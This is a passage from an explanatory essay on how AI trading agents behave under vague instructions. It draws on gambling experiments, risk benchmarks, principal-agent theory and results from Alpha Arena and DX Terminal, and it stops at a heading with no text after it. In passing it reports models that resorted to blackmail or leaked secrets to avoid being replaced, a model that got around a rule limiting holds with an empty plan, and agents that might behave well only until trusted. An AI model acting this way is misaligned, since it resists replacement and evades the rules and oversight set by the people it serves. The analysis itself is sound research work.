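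LLaMA went bankrupt more because it kept betting than because it made large bets. When it had to bet $70 a round, it usually stopped after its first loss or never played, and it went bankrupt in 2% of games. That rose to 5% when it chose a stake once and had to keep it, and to 85% when it could choose again every round. In that last case, its average bet was less than half as large, but it played about 16 rounds per game instead of one. In a losing game, each further bet adds to the chance of ruin, so betting too often and taking too much risk were largely the same problem here.

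Models that could choose their bets also took more risk after losing. A single loss led them to raise the share of their balance at stake by 58% on average, compared with 10% for fixed bets, where the share rises only because the balance has shrunk. (Human fund managers who trail their rivals sometimes raise their risk too.)

### What the goal added

A second game tested the effect of goals more cleanly. In each round, the model could leave with its money or invest in one of three gambles, all of which lost money on average. The riskiest gamble had the same expected loss as the safest, so choosing it added risk without improving the average return. Models that had to set their own target went bankrupt in about 36% of games, compared with 19% for those that didn't, and they chose the riskiest gamble more often. The effect ranged from 33 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini to almost nothing for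 Gemma.

A target can make risk attractive because an agent that has fallen far behind can catch up quickly only by making an unlikely bet with a high payoff. A target could also limit the damage by giving a winning agent a point at which to stop, but the models often raised their targets during play, in 25% to 37% of games by a strict count.

The instruction to maximise the reward, which is closer to what a trading user might write, raised bankruptcy rates at the slot machine but had no separate effect in this second game. The experiments therefore support the worry about profit goals less firmly than the worry about letting a model choose its own stakes and targets.

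A more explicit instruction helped. Lee and colleagues told the models that the slot machine had a negative expected value and that stopping at once was the best choice by that measure. The average gap in bankruptcy rates between free and fixed bets fell from 22 percentage points to 8. Gemini's gap fell from 20 points to 2, but LLaMA still went bankrupt in 47% of its free-bet games.

These numbers are hard to apply to trading. The correct bet in both games is zero, but a trader may have a real edge and need to decide how much to bet on it. The models were also small or old. In the runs that tested the explicit instruction, the two GPT models never went bankrupt, whether or not they were given it.

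### Newer models

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, had nine newer models choose between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely payoffs. They varied the sure amount to find where each model switched from one to the other. Most switched when the sure amount was close to the gamble's expected value, and GPT-5.6 Sol switched almost exactly there. The models' written answers suggest that this is because they often calculate the expected value of each option and pick the option with the higher one. Choosing a position size this way leads to the bottom row of the table.

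But the leading models became more cautious as the stakes rose. The gambles paid either half or one and a half times their expected value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. In exchange for certainty, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 5% of the expected value at $10 and 15% at $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol went from zero to 8%, and Claude Sonnet 5 from 10% to 24%. An investor who followed the Kelly criterion and whose entire wealth depended on such a gamble would give up 13%. She would give up almost nothing if the gamble were a small part of her wealth, so being nearly risk-neutral over $10 is not a mistake.

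A trading agent makes many small decisions about what may be all of someone's savings. If it treats each one as a small gamble, it could be close to risk-neutral every time and take far too much risk in total. The models in this experiment were not asked how much to stake, so the results don't show whether they would make that mistake.

The description of the client also mattered, and a bare instruction to trade on signals leaves it out. In one scenario, the model managed the retirement savings of schoolteachers and had to choose between a fund with a guaranteed return and one that would return either 12% or 2% a year. Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were all willing to give up more than a fifth of the expected return for certainty. Opus 5 explained that pensions are fixed promises and that a shortfall would hurt people who could not easily recover, though a model's explanation may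 not reflect what produced its choice. Opus 5.5 was even more cautious and often refused to choose.

A model can also know the right rule for sizing bets and fail to use it. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gave five models a bankroll and had them bet on a simulated season of English Premier League football, using real odds from 2023–24. It told them to maximise the bankroll's long-term growth, which is the goal of Kelly's rule. Nearly every model discussed the rule. Yet in 9 of the 25 runs the model used no principled method for sizing its bets, and in 7 it wrote code for Kelly's rule but never called it when betting. One run by Kimi K2.5 ended when the model accidentally staked 98% of its remaining money on a single match.

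Six of the 25 runs ended with nothing, and all five models lost money on average, with losses ranging from 8% for GPT-5.4 to 90% for Kimi K2.5. Poor bet sizing made the losses worse, but Grady and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to forecasts that were less accurate than the bookmakers' odds. The rules required at least one bet on every matchday, although a penny was enough. In one run, GPT-5.4 concluded that it had no edge and bet pennies for the rest of the season.

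## Is this a principal-agent problem if the AI has no interests of its own?

When a human money manager trades too much, economists usually look for what he gains by it, which may be a commission on every trade or a bonus if a risky bet pays off. A language model gets neither. If it loses a saver's house deposit, it is no poorer and won't have to explain the loss to her. The economic theory of principals and agents is largely about conflicting interests, so it may not apply to a delegate with no interests of its own.

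The answer affects which remedy to choose. A principal whose agent has different interests can try to change what the agent gains or loses. If the agent doesn't know what she wants, she has to tell it or limit the harm it can do as a result.

### The classical account

The economist Michael Jensen started from the idea that people pursue their own objectives, which creates conflicts of interest that are costly for organizations, according to *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (2025). The best-known statement of this idea is Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976), which defined agency cost as the sum of the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on bonding, and the residual loss (TheoryHub, *Agency costs*). Bonding is whatever the agent does at his own expense to guarantee good behavior, such as paying for an audit. The residual loss is what the principal still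 loses because his interests and the agent's diverge.

Suppose the saver hires a human manager for her $10,000. She pays an accountant $50 a year to check his trades, he spends $30 on insurance against his own misconduct, and he still trades more than she would like, which costs her $120. Together these make an agency cost of $200. More checking is worth paying for only as long as each extra dollar saves at least a dollar elsewhere, so even the best arrangement usually leaves some residual loss.

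Conflicting interests do harm mainly when the principal can't see what the agent does, because she then can't pay him only for the work she wants. Economists call this problem moral hazard. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates it with a gold mine. A miner who works hard makes a $2,000 find two-thirds of the time, and one who shirks does so one-third of the time. Otherwise the mine yields $500. The owner can see how much gold the miner finds but not how hard he works. On a fixed wage he shirks, and the owner's expected profit is $1,000. A $100 bonus for a $2,000 find is enough to make him work, and it raises her expected profit to about $1,433.

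The bonus works because the miner wants money.

### An agent with nothing to gain

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) doubts that financial incentives can work on an AI system. He quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who wrote that "robots don't necessarily care about money." Fines and prison don't deter a program either. A developer could perhaps build an agent that cared about its own wealth, but that would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to solve. Kolt argues that the usual problem with human agents is motivation, while with AI agents it is often competence, because a model can fail at a task unlike anything in its training.

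Neither word quite fits an agent that puts the house deposit into one chip stock. It may be willing to serve the saver and good at picking stocks, and still not know that she needs the money in the spring. The nearest match in economics is the theory of incomplete contracts. A complete contract would state what the agent must do and what it gets in return in every possible circumstance. No real contract does this. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, which doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten.

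Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that an AI system's reward function, the formula that scores its behavior, is incomplete for much the same reasons that contracts are. These reasons also apply to a trading mandate. The saver may not think of a circumstance, or she may decide it is too unlikely to include. Some of what matters to her, such as how she would feel about losing a fifth of her savings, is hard to put into words that anyone could check. She may also plan to start with a rough instruction and revise it after seeing what the agent does. Forgetting to mention the house deposit is a mistake, but some of these omissions are sensible. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers should expect gaps and look for the best incomplete reward function, as economists look for the best incomplete contract.

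One classical remedy for principal-agent problems doesn't work for AI systems. If a contract can't cover everything, the principal can sometimes sell the business to the agent, who then bears every gain and loss and so has good reason to run it well. The equivalent for an AI system would be to give it the person's true preferences as its goal, but the problem arose because she couldn't write those preferences down.

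Human contracts also come with implied terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a worker paid for each box she carries across a room. If a vase appears in her path, she walks around it, although her contract has no term about vases. She knows she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over.

That robot is a poor picture of today's trading agents, because language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people expect of one another. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) argues that training models to follow instructions also makes them better at inferring what a request leaves out. But common knowledge fills only some gaps. A model can infer that the vase should be left standing because nearly everyone wants that. Savers differ widely in how much drawdown they can bear, so an agent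 can't infer a particular saver's tolerance from social norms. The test with teachers' pensions suggested that models can use such facts when they have them.

### What happens to the things left out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows what an agent does to the things its goal omits. In the paper's model, a person cares about several things, and more of each is always better. The agent receives a *proxy objective*, a measurable goal that stands in for everything she cares about but depends on only some of it. All of these things draw on a shared, limited resource, so once that resource is fully used, the agent can't get more of one without giving up some of another. The agent keeps raising the proxy as far as it can.

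If this process settles down, everything left out of the agent's goal ends at its lowest possible level. If one of those things were still above its minimum, the agent could give up a little of it and use the freed resource to get more of something in its goal. That would raise its score, so the process would not yet have settled.

Suppose the saver cares equally about a high return, low costs and shallow drawdowns. She scores each from zero upwards and adds up the three scores. The squares of the scores can't total more than 36, so each further point on any score uses up more of that limit than the last. (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a limit of the same form in an example about recommending online content.) She starts with a cautious account and tells the agent only to raise the return, which it does by lowering the other two scores equally.

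| Return | Low costs | Shallow drawdowns | Her total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 10.4 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 9.7 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

At first the agent makes her better off, because the account was too cautious. A short trial would therefore look like a success, and she might then give the agent more money just as it started to do harm.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that two conditions must hold for the harm to have no limit. Whatever the goal omits must be able to fall far enough, and there must be no trade-off that is always available and that the person would always accept. Someone who would always accept one more point of drawdown for one more point of return, in a market that always offered that exchange, would never be worse off however far the agent went. Someone who gambles with $20 a week may come close to this, unlike someone saving for a house.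 Robinhood's customers fund separate accounts for their agents, which limits the damage as long as losses can't exceed the balance.

The principal-agent model fits excess risk well, because an agent that pursues only expected return will expose the saver to more risk to get it. The model fits overtrading less well. If the agent's goal is profit after trading costs, an agent that trades on every weak signal is failing at its own goal. The model fits better when the agent measures profit before costs, as most published tests of AI trading systems do, because the agent's goal then omits those costs.

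*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) suggests another way overtrading could arise. In its main example, an agent passes through an intermediate state on the way to a goal worth a large reward, M. After reaching the goal, it must wait a long time before it can try again. Suppose the reward function mistakenly gives M/20 for each step spent in the intermediate state. An agent that pursues the goal collects M only about once per cycle, so if a cycle takes much more than 20 steps, the agent scores higher by staying in the intermediate state and never reaching the goal.

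Trading is likewise a means to profit. If a model's training or prompt gave even slight credit for trading itself, the model might keep trading whether or not the trades made money. This is only a possibility, since the example concerns reward functions in general and not a trading model.

Both theories also assume an agent that pushes its score as high as it can. NeurIPS accepted Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), but one concern in the review summary was whether the results apply to current real-world settings. Language models don't usually maximize a single number, and several of the newest became more cautious as the stakes rose. The theory is better at predicting which things will get worse than how much worse they will get.

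### How much discretion should a biased agent have?

A principal who can't state the goal completely can still restrict the agent's choices. The economist Bengt Holmström began studying this problem in 1980, and *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard version of his model. In this model, the principal can't pay the agent to behave well, so it fits an AI system better than the gold mine example does.

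Suppose the right position size on any day is a share of the account between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the agent can see the right size, but it always prefers that size plus 0.2. The saver's loss is the square of the difference between the actual position and the right one.

If she allows no discretion, her best choice is to fix the position at 0.5, which gives an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. If she allows full discretion, including borrowing to take positions as high as 1.2, every position is 0.2 too large and her loss is always 0.04. So even a biased agent is better than a fixed rule here, because it has useful information.

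A cap does better than either. If she sets it at c, her expected loss is

0.04 × (c − 0.2) + [0.2³ + (1 − c)³] / 3

The first term covers the days when the agent takes its preferred position, and the second covers the days when that position is larger than c and the cap holds the agent to c. The sum is smallest when (1 − c)² = 0.04, which gives a cap of 0.8 and an expected loss of 0.029.

The cap takes effect whenever the right size is above 0.6. On those days the right size averages 0.8, so the capped position is correct on average. It is also never more than 0.2 from the right size, so the saver does at least as well every day as she would have without the cap.

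The best cap falls as the bias grows:

| Agent's bias | Loss with no cap | Best cap | Loss with best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.8 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.7 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.6 | 0.075 |

If the bias is above about 0.29, using an uncapped agent is worse than fixing the position at 0.5. Once the bias reaches 0.5, the agent shouldn't have any discretion.

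The calculation doesn't depend on why the agent is biased. A human manager who gets a share of the profits may want larger positions out of greed. A model may choose the same positions because it interpreted "maximise profit" to mean that the saver doesn't mind risk. Her loss and the best cap are the same in both cases. A cap helps even when the model misjudges her risk tolerance in both directions. If the positions are 0.2 too large half the time and 0.2 too small the other half, a cap of 0.8 lowers her expected loss from 0.040 to 0.035, though it has no effect when the positions are too small.

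The cause does matter for other remedies. Changing the manager's pay might cure his greed but wouldn't affect the model. Telling the model that the money is for a house deposit might correct its trading, but the manager already knows this.

To choose the best cap, the saver has to know both the agent's bias and how often each position size is right. He and colleagues ask what she should do if she doesn't know these frequencies and wants to limit her loss on the worst possible day. With a bias of 0.2, full discretion guarantees a loss of at most 0.04, and no fixed set of permitted positions can guarantee a lower limit. The best random choice of limits lowers this bound only to about 0.039. The 0.8 cap has the same worst case as full discretion, so it offers no advantage by this standard.

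The model also assumes that the agent can see the right size. In practice, the agent can see market conditions, but the right size depends partly on the saver's plans, which the agent may not know.

### Habits that act like preferences

An agent can be biased without having desires. Economists usually infer preferences from choices, and a model that regularly trades more than its user would choose behaves as if it preferred to trade. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call an AI system "weakly strategic" if its reward function differs from what people value, because it will then increase its reward even when that makes those people worse off.

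Riedl and Desai give an example in which a user asks an agent to buy a phonograph for less than $500, and two sellers offer the same one. The agent chooses the more expensive seller because that seller has promised to help end animal cruelty, which matches a value the agent acquired in training. The agent gains nothing from this choice, but the user pays more because of a preference that isn't hers.

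Less admirable examples include the coding agents that edited programs that had no bugs left, and the three models whose unanimous calls in calm markets were nearly all to buy. The models already had these tendencies, so a user who wrote a vague instruction would get them without asking for them.

Rauba and colleagues go further, arguing that language-model agents meet both conditions of a true principal-agent problem, private information and conflicting goals. The private information includes what the agent has read, its internal computations, and reasoning that its written explanation may not reflect. A person could try to check all of it, but if that takes longer than doing the task, there is no point in delegating. As evidence of conflicting goals, they cite simulated tests in which models from every developer tested sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when that was the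 only way to avoid being replaced or to achieve their goals. On this view, an agent that secretly works against its principal is a case of moral hazard. An agent that behaves well only until the principal trusts it is a case of adverse selection, because it hides what kind of agent it is, much as the seller of a used car might hide its faults.

One objection is that economic models assume people are rational maximisers, and they are not. Rauba and colleagues reply that the assumption suits AI agents better than people, because developers train the agents to optimise an objective. But a trained model may still optimise poorly in use, as the football-betting test showed.

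Their argument about private information is convincing, though trading is easier to monitor than most work. The broker records every order, so only the reasons for the orders are hidden. Their argument about goals is weaker for trading. The tests they cite gave the models a threat or a conflict, and an instruction to trade on signals normally contains neither. Kolt describes limited but growing evidence that current agents pursue self-interest. A trained habit is enough to explain the overtrading seen so far.

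### Who earns when the agent trades

The companies that build and sell the agent do have interests. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, treat the seller, rather than the model, as the party with something to hide. Sellers often charge by the token, the small unit of text a model reads or writes, so they earn more when the agent thinks at length about easy problems. They can also earn more by secretly using a cheaper model. Robinhood plans to charge by the token, so a trading agent that checks the market more often will cost its user more, whether or not the checks lead to better trades.

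Sreenivas and Larson study a contract that instead gives the seller a share of the value of the result. The seller secretly chooses which model to run and how many tokens to use. Quality rises with the number of tokens but levels off. If the share is too small, the seller does no work. In many cases, the seller switches from the cheap model to a better one only when the share reaches a second, higher threshold. With only one model available, the best share for the buyer to offer is the square root of the smallest share that would get the seller to start. If the seller would start at 4%, the buyer should offer 20%. She then gets 80% of the highest possible quality and keeps 64% of the highest possible value.

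They calibrated the model on mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions, where right answers are easy to count. Luck affects a month's trading profit much more than it affects those scores. A share of the profit would also reward the seller for the saver's gains without giving it a reason to limit her drawdowns. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe the general problem, which economists studied in the 1990s, that strong rewards for what is easy to measure draw effort away from what is not. For example, a garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair encourages them to tell customers they need repairs.

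Brokers can also earn from trading activity, even if they charge no commission, because the trading firms that fill their customers' orders may pay them. When a human broker trades a client's account for the income, the practice is called churning. An AI agent could produce the same result without caring about the income, because the company that writes its standing prompt and sets its default schedule can make it more active, as one market simulation's designers did with their agents.

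Riedl and Desai call the broader danger the "agentic loyalty problem." In their main example, a user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 and for $450 but buys it for $450, because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The user got what she asked for within her limit, so she has no reason to complain and may never learn about the lower price. A human agent who did this would have breached the legal duty of loyalty.

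The company can easily add such a preference by putting it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the user doesn't normally see. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's published rules required its models to put the platform's and developer's instructions ahead of the user's. A broker could use the same method to favor an expensive data subscription or a strategy that trades every night. But Riedl and Desai's example is hypothetical, and a broker also has a reason to restrain its agents, since customers who lose their savings stop trading.

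Under the duty of loyalty, an agent must act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job. Kolt points out that this saves the principal from having to prohibit every way an agent might take advantage of her. He discusses several ways to apply the duty to AI agents, such as requiring them to disclose conflicts of interest, or having the law presume that an agent was disloyal unless it could explain how its actions served the user. Riedl and Desai propose that developers train models to be loyal, alongside the usual aims of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

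Kolt concedes that designing an AI system to be loyal is, at some level, the whole problem of making AI do what people want. Rules against hidden deals are more practical because they apply to companies, which do respond to money and penalties. But a perfectly loyal agent could still lose the house deposit. Although it wouldn't use a gap in the mandate for someone else's benefit, it could fill that gap differently than the saver would have.

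### Delegating to an imperfect agent

People often delegate to agents whose interests differ from their own. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, mention clients who use a financial adviser despite fees they would rather not pay, because the adviser knows more than they do. They weigh how closely an agent's values match the principal's against the accuracy of its beliefs and its *reach*, the range of actions and problems open to it.

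They prove that a principal who is willing to delegate every possible decision must see the agent's values as almost perfectly aligned with hers, and must also trust its beliefs. Delegating a particular kind of decision requires much less. In one example, a person thinks the chance of rain is 50% and must decide whether to accept a bet on it at an unknown price. The agent will put the chance at either 60% or 40%. She thinks its forecasts are too timid, and that rain is certain if it gives 60% and impossible if it gives 40%. She should let the agent decide whatever the price, even though it will refuse some expensive bets that she would accept if she knew its forecast.

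The proofs assume that both sides maximise expected utility, which Herrmann and colleagues admit rarely holds in practice. Still, the distinction is useful for a trading mandate. A saver could reasonably let an agent with a mild bias towards buying keep her portfolio at 60% stocks, because the fixed target limits how much the bias can affect its trades. An instruction to "trade on signals" comes much closer to letting the agent make any decision that might arise.

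Watching the market for longer than a person could is a potential drawback of delegation as well as a benefit. An agent that watches all night will find opportunities its owner would have slept through, but it will also face many decisions she would never have had to make, a lot of them prompted by false alarms.

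## What have AI trading agents done with loose instructions?

In October 2025 the American AI lab Nof1 ran a contest called Alpha Arena, in which it gave six language models $10,000 each and told them to make as much profit as they could. In 2026 DX Research Group, which builds platforms where AI agents trade, published records of two much larger groups of agents that followed instructions from users. Most of the agents in all three trials lost money. Vague instructions probably contributed, but some of the losses came from the software around the models and some from trading without any edge.

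### Six models and one prompt

Two of the models in Alpha Arena were Chinese (Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.1) and four were American (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They traded perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies. These futures are contracts for betting on a rise or fall in a price, usually with leverage. The harness called each model every two or three minutes for about 17 days, or roughly 10,000 times. Each call supplied prices, volumes and technical indicators but no news, and the model could open a position, close one or hold.

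According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, the Alpha Arena prompt covered expected fees and position sizing, and it included the model's Sharpe ratio at every call to discourage wild bets. But profit was the only goal, and each model still had to choose its own position sizes and leverage. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) puts the leverage limit at 20x.

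The models filled those gaps in very different ways. The table lists the final results, from Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*, alongside the habits Nof1 saw in trial runs before the contest.

| Model | Profit or loss on $10,000 | Habits in the trial runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +$2,232 | Largest positions, highest stated confidence, exits set closest to the entry price |
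| DeepSeek V3.1 | +$489 | Exits set far from the entry price |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −$3,081 | One or two positions at a time, hardly ever a bet on a fall |
| Grok 4 | −$4,531 | Longest holding times, usually the fewest trades |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −$5,671 | Most trades, often closing early against its own plan |
| GPT-5 | −$6,267 | Lowest stated confidence, frequent bets on a fall |

In the contest itself, Gemini made 238 trades and Claude made 38, or about fourteen a day against two. Sina counts 43 for Qwen.

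Gemini traded often, but fees accounted for only $1,331 of its $5,671 loss. Qwen paid the most in fees, $1,654, because the exchange charged a percentage of each position and Qwen's positions were large. The average trade cost Qwen about $38 in fees, compared with less than $6 for Gemini. The number of trades is therefore a poor measure of overtrading unless one also knows their size.

The excess risk is easier to see. By October 27 the two winners, Qwen and DeepSeek, had both doubled their money. A week later Qwen had fallen at least 39% from that peak and DeepSeek 48%. The six accounts together lost 28%.

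The ranking is weak evidence of which model trades best. While the contest was still running, Ross (2025), in *Zero alpha*, simulated a trader that bought and sold the same coins at random, with similar leverage and frequency. About 10% of the random runs did as well as the best model had done by then. With six contestants, the chance that at least one would do that well by luck is about 47%, if their results are independent. Ross found that by the end of the contest, none of the models had done better than random trading could explain.

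### Trading less by betting more

The agents had traded even more in Nof1's trial runs. They took quick, tiny gains that fees wiped out, and trading costs dominated the results. In response, Nof1 rewrote the prompt to require a plan for closing each position, with a profit target, a stop-loss (a price at which to sell to limit losses) and a condition that would cancel the plan. The new prompt also encouraged fewer, larger positions, introduced leverage, and tied each position's size to the model's stated confidence.

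Making fewer trades and waiting for bigger price moves help with fees, but leverage doesn't, because the fee on a position ten times as large is ten times as high. If a trade gains less than it costs, leverage only multiplies the loss. Allowing leverage as part of the fix for overtrading also made it easier to take excess risk. Nof1 said it allowed leverage because traders on this exchange normally use it and because it produces results faster, which is more useful for an experiment than for someone investing their savings.

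Tying position size to confidence added to the problem, since Nof1 had noticed that the models' confidence seemed unrelated to their results. In an October 31 snapshot in Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained*, Qwen had an average confidence of 83 out of 100 and leverage of 16.7, DeepSeek had 69 and 12.9, and Claude had 66 and 12.3. The most confident model used the most leverage, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

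One trade that Nof1 published in full shows how much risk a cautious-sounding model could take. On October 19, Claude had an account of about $10,300 and bought $67,000 of bitcoin. In its reasoning, Claude called for a "selective approach" and "precise risk management". Even if the stop-loss, set 1.5% below the purchase price, worked as intended, Claude could lose a tenth of the account on the trade. Bitcoin rose 2.8%, and the account gained about $1,800.

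By then Claude also held two other cryptocurrencies. All three positions were bets on a rise, and together they were worth 7.4 times the account's value, so a 14% fall in all three would have wiped out the account if the stop-losses failed. Claude's plan to sell one of the other coins if bitcoin fell below $105,000 was evidently based on the link between their prices.

The same trade is also evidence that repeated prompting does not by itself make a model trade. The harness called Claude 443 times in a row while Claude held the bitcoin, and Claude kept to its plan each time. In an earlier trial, Nof1 had tried a rule that allowed no more than three holds in a row. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got around the rule without trading by filing a new "trading plan" that changed nothing and then holding again.

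Small ambiguities in the prompt also changed the models' behavior. Nof1 used "free collateral" and "available cash" to mean the same thing. The models sometimes interpreted the terms correctly and sometimes became indecisive, until Nof1 defined them. Several models also misread price data listed from newest to oldest, despite a note explaining the order, until Nof1 changed the text. A saver who writes her own instructions wouldn't normally notice these errors.

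### Four versions of the contest

Nof1 ran another contest, Season 1.5, from November 20 to early December 2025, this time varying the instructions. The models traded tokens that track American technology stocks. Sina reports that eight models each traded $10,000 in each of four versions of the contest, for a total of 32 accounts and $320,000. The baseline version had no extra constraints. The second, "Monk Mode", required strict stop-losses and, according to the student project *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, emphasized capital preservation and survival. In the third, each model could see its rivals' balances and rankings, and in the fourth, Nof1 lifted the limits on leverage.

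Only six of the 32 accounts made money, and together the accounts lost about a third of their value. Grok 4.20 did best, gaining 35% with 158 trades in the version with the rankings. With the same prompt, Qwen made 1,418 trades, or about 100 a day. Qwen had made only 43 trades in a contest of similar length a few weeks earlier, so its low trading frequency in one market did not predict how it would respond to a loose instruction in another.

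This design could have shown how much the instruction matters, because only the instruction changed while the models and the market stayed the same. But each model had only one account in each version, and over two weeks, luck can easily hide the effect of a few sentences. The overall tally doesn't show whether the accounts in Monk Mode lost less, or why Grok traded so little in its best version. Grok may have reacted to the rankings, or market conditions may have led it to trade less.

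Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, concluded from the two contests that handing money to a language model to trade on its own doesn't work yet. The company has since planned a second season with its own models and longer trials, but that season had not started as of late November 2026.

### Thousands of users and one model

Unlike Alpha Arena, DX Terminal Pro had ordinary users, who put real money into 3,505 accounts. The event ran for 21 days, from February 26 to March 18, 2026, and charged a 2.3% trading fee. The agents traded twelve memecoins, cryptocurrencies whose prices depend almost entirely on attention, and the organizers periodically eliminated the weakest coin. Owners could write a strategy in their own words and adjust five settings, but only the agents could choose the trades. Every agent used the same Qwen model and prompt template, so the main differences between accounts came from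 what their owners had asked for and what the accounts already held.

DX Research Group built both of the platforms it studied, so it has an interest in finding that the software around a model matters more than the model. It also had access to every prompt and order, which no outsider could have had. It has not hidden bad results, and the later of its two papers lists three earlier findings that the group had to withdraw.

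Barton and colleagues reported in September that the median account ended the event with 49% of its money and that 16% of accounts made a profit. Fees alone could have caused much of this loss. An agent that moved its whole account from one coin to another and paid a 2.3% fee each time would lose half its money after 30 trades. The average agent made more than 80 trades, though many of those trades used only part of the account. Falling coin prices must explain some of the rest.

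Owners as a group did much better than the median, withdrawing 92% of the cryptocurrency they had deposited. Either the large accounts lost far less than the small ones, or the owners of large accounts kept more of their money out of the market.

### The same leverage in every market

DX Research Group's second platform opened in June 2026. Users created 500 to 600 agents on it, about 100 of which were active at any time. The agents traded perpetual futures on about 100 cryptocurrencies and other assets, mostly with $10,000 of pretend money at live prices. A few users traded small amounts of real money.

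Barton and colleagues compared these agents with human traders on the same exchange, using figures up to August 15.

| | AI agents | Human traders |
|---|---|---|
| Trades that made money (four days) | 41% | 50% |
| Accounts in profit over the week | 15% | 53% |
| Median holding time | 2.05 hours | 2.18 hours |
| Trades that bet on a rise | 78% | 60% |
| Median exposure relative to the account | 0.096 | 0.022 |

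The agents held their positions for about as long as people did, but they took four to five times as much exposure and bet on rising prices much more often.

This comparison probably overstates how well human traders do, because the sample came from the exchange's leaderboard and its traders may be more skilled than average. It also covers only four days, in which the agents completed just 353 trades. On the other hand, the pretend-money accounts had no charges for the gap between buying and selling prices or for holding leveraged positions overnight, so the same trades would have done worse with real money.

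Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 completed positions into six groups by how much the price had moved in the previous day. The agents' median leverage was five in every group, even though the typical hourly move was 5.7 times as large in the most volatile group as in the calmest. The correlation between volatility and leverage was almost exactly zero.

A 20% move against a position with leverage of five wipes it out. That is about 13 times a normal day's move in the calmest group of markets, so it should almost never happen there, but only 2.3 times in the most volatile group. The agents also took somewhat larger positions in volatile markets, with a median of about $5,000, compared with $3,500 in the calmest. Their median loss per position rose with volatility from 0.1% to 1%, and still rose about sixfold when Barton and colleagues left out liquidated positions.

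Leverage of five is less alarming here than it would be for a whole account, because a separate sum of money backed each position. A $5,000 position put about $1,000 at risk, or a tenth of the starting balance, so an agent could survive several liquidations. Even so, the 3.2% of positions that were liquidated accounted for 74% of all the money lost on losing positions.

Of the 205 liquidations, 128 came from agents that followed a momentum strategy (buying what has recently risen) and whose users had set the trading frequency to its maximum. These agents held about 11% of all positions. Roughly 18% of their positions ended in liquidation, compared with 1.4% of other agents' positions. Momentum agents with a lower frequency setting held 411 positions, none of which were liquidated.

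This suggests that overtrading and excess risk go together, as they did for the model that kept playing the slot machine. But users who chose the highest frequency may also have wanted more risk, in which case the setting didn't cause the liquidations. Choosing the maximum is also a fairly specific instruction, so some of these users may have got what they asked for without knowing how often it would end in liquidation.

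### Buying what is on the screen

Agents that were told to trade on signals, but not where to find them, tended to focus on the assets highlighted in the harness. On the second platform, the prompt listed nine "movers": the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three most traded assets. These nine made up 46.5% of new positions, compared with the 8.9% expected if the agents had picked at random.

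To check whether agents chose the listed assets simply because they were better opportunities, Barton and colleagues compared the third-biggest gainer, which was on the list, with the fourth-biggest, which was not. Agents chose the third 290 times and the fourth 160 times, and a more careful estimate of the list's effect is a factor of 1.75. This is the strongest causal evidence in either paper, because the two assets were nearly the same in every other way the researchers measured.

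Agents that followed the list bought after prices had already moved. In the four hours before an agent opened a position, the price had moved an average of 1.4% in the direction of the trade. Over the next four hours, the average return was slightly negative and too close to zero to distinguish from chance. When agents chased a recent rise, the assets they picked did slightly worse over the next hour than random picks would have.

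In the memecoin event, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought a coin called FEET within one hour on March 1, at a peak of 441 purchases a minute. The agents couldn't communicate, but they all saw the same market data, and each purchase raised the price and volume that the next agent saw. Selling spread in the same way. Barton and colleagues counted 3,878 occasions on which at least ten agents sold the same coin within ten minutes. Sharing a model and a prompt probably made this herding worse, though human traders also rush to buy whatever is getting attention.

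None of these owners had asked their agents to follow the crowd, but an owner who asked for "momentum," or only for profit, gave the agent no reason to ignore a coin that was rising quickly because other agents were buying it.

There is some evidence that agents also tended to sell at poor times. On the second platform, the price moved at least 3% in the agent's favor within 24 hours of purchase for 43% of positions, and about half of those positions still lost money. This evidence is limited because the typical agent sold after about two hours, so some of the favorable moves may have come after the sale. In markets this volatile, a random purchase would also often be 3% ahead at some point in the next day.

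### Did concrete instructions pay?

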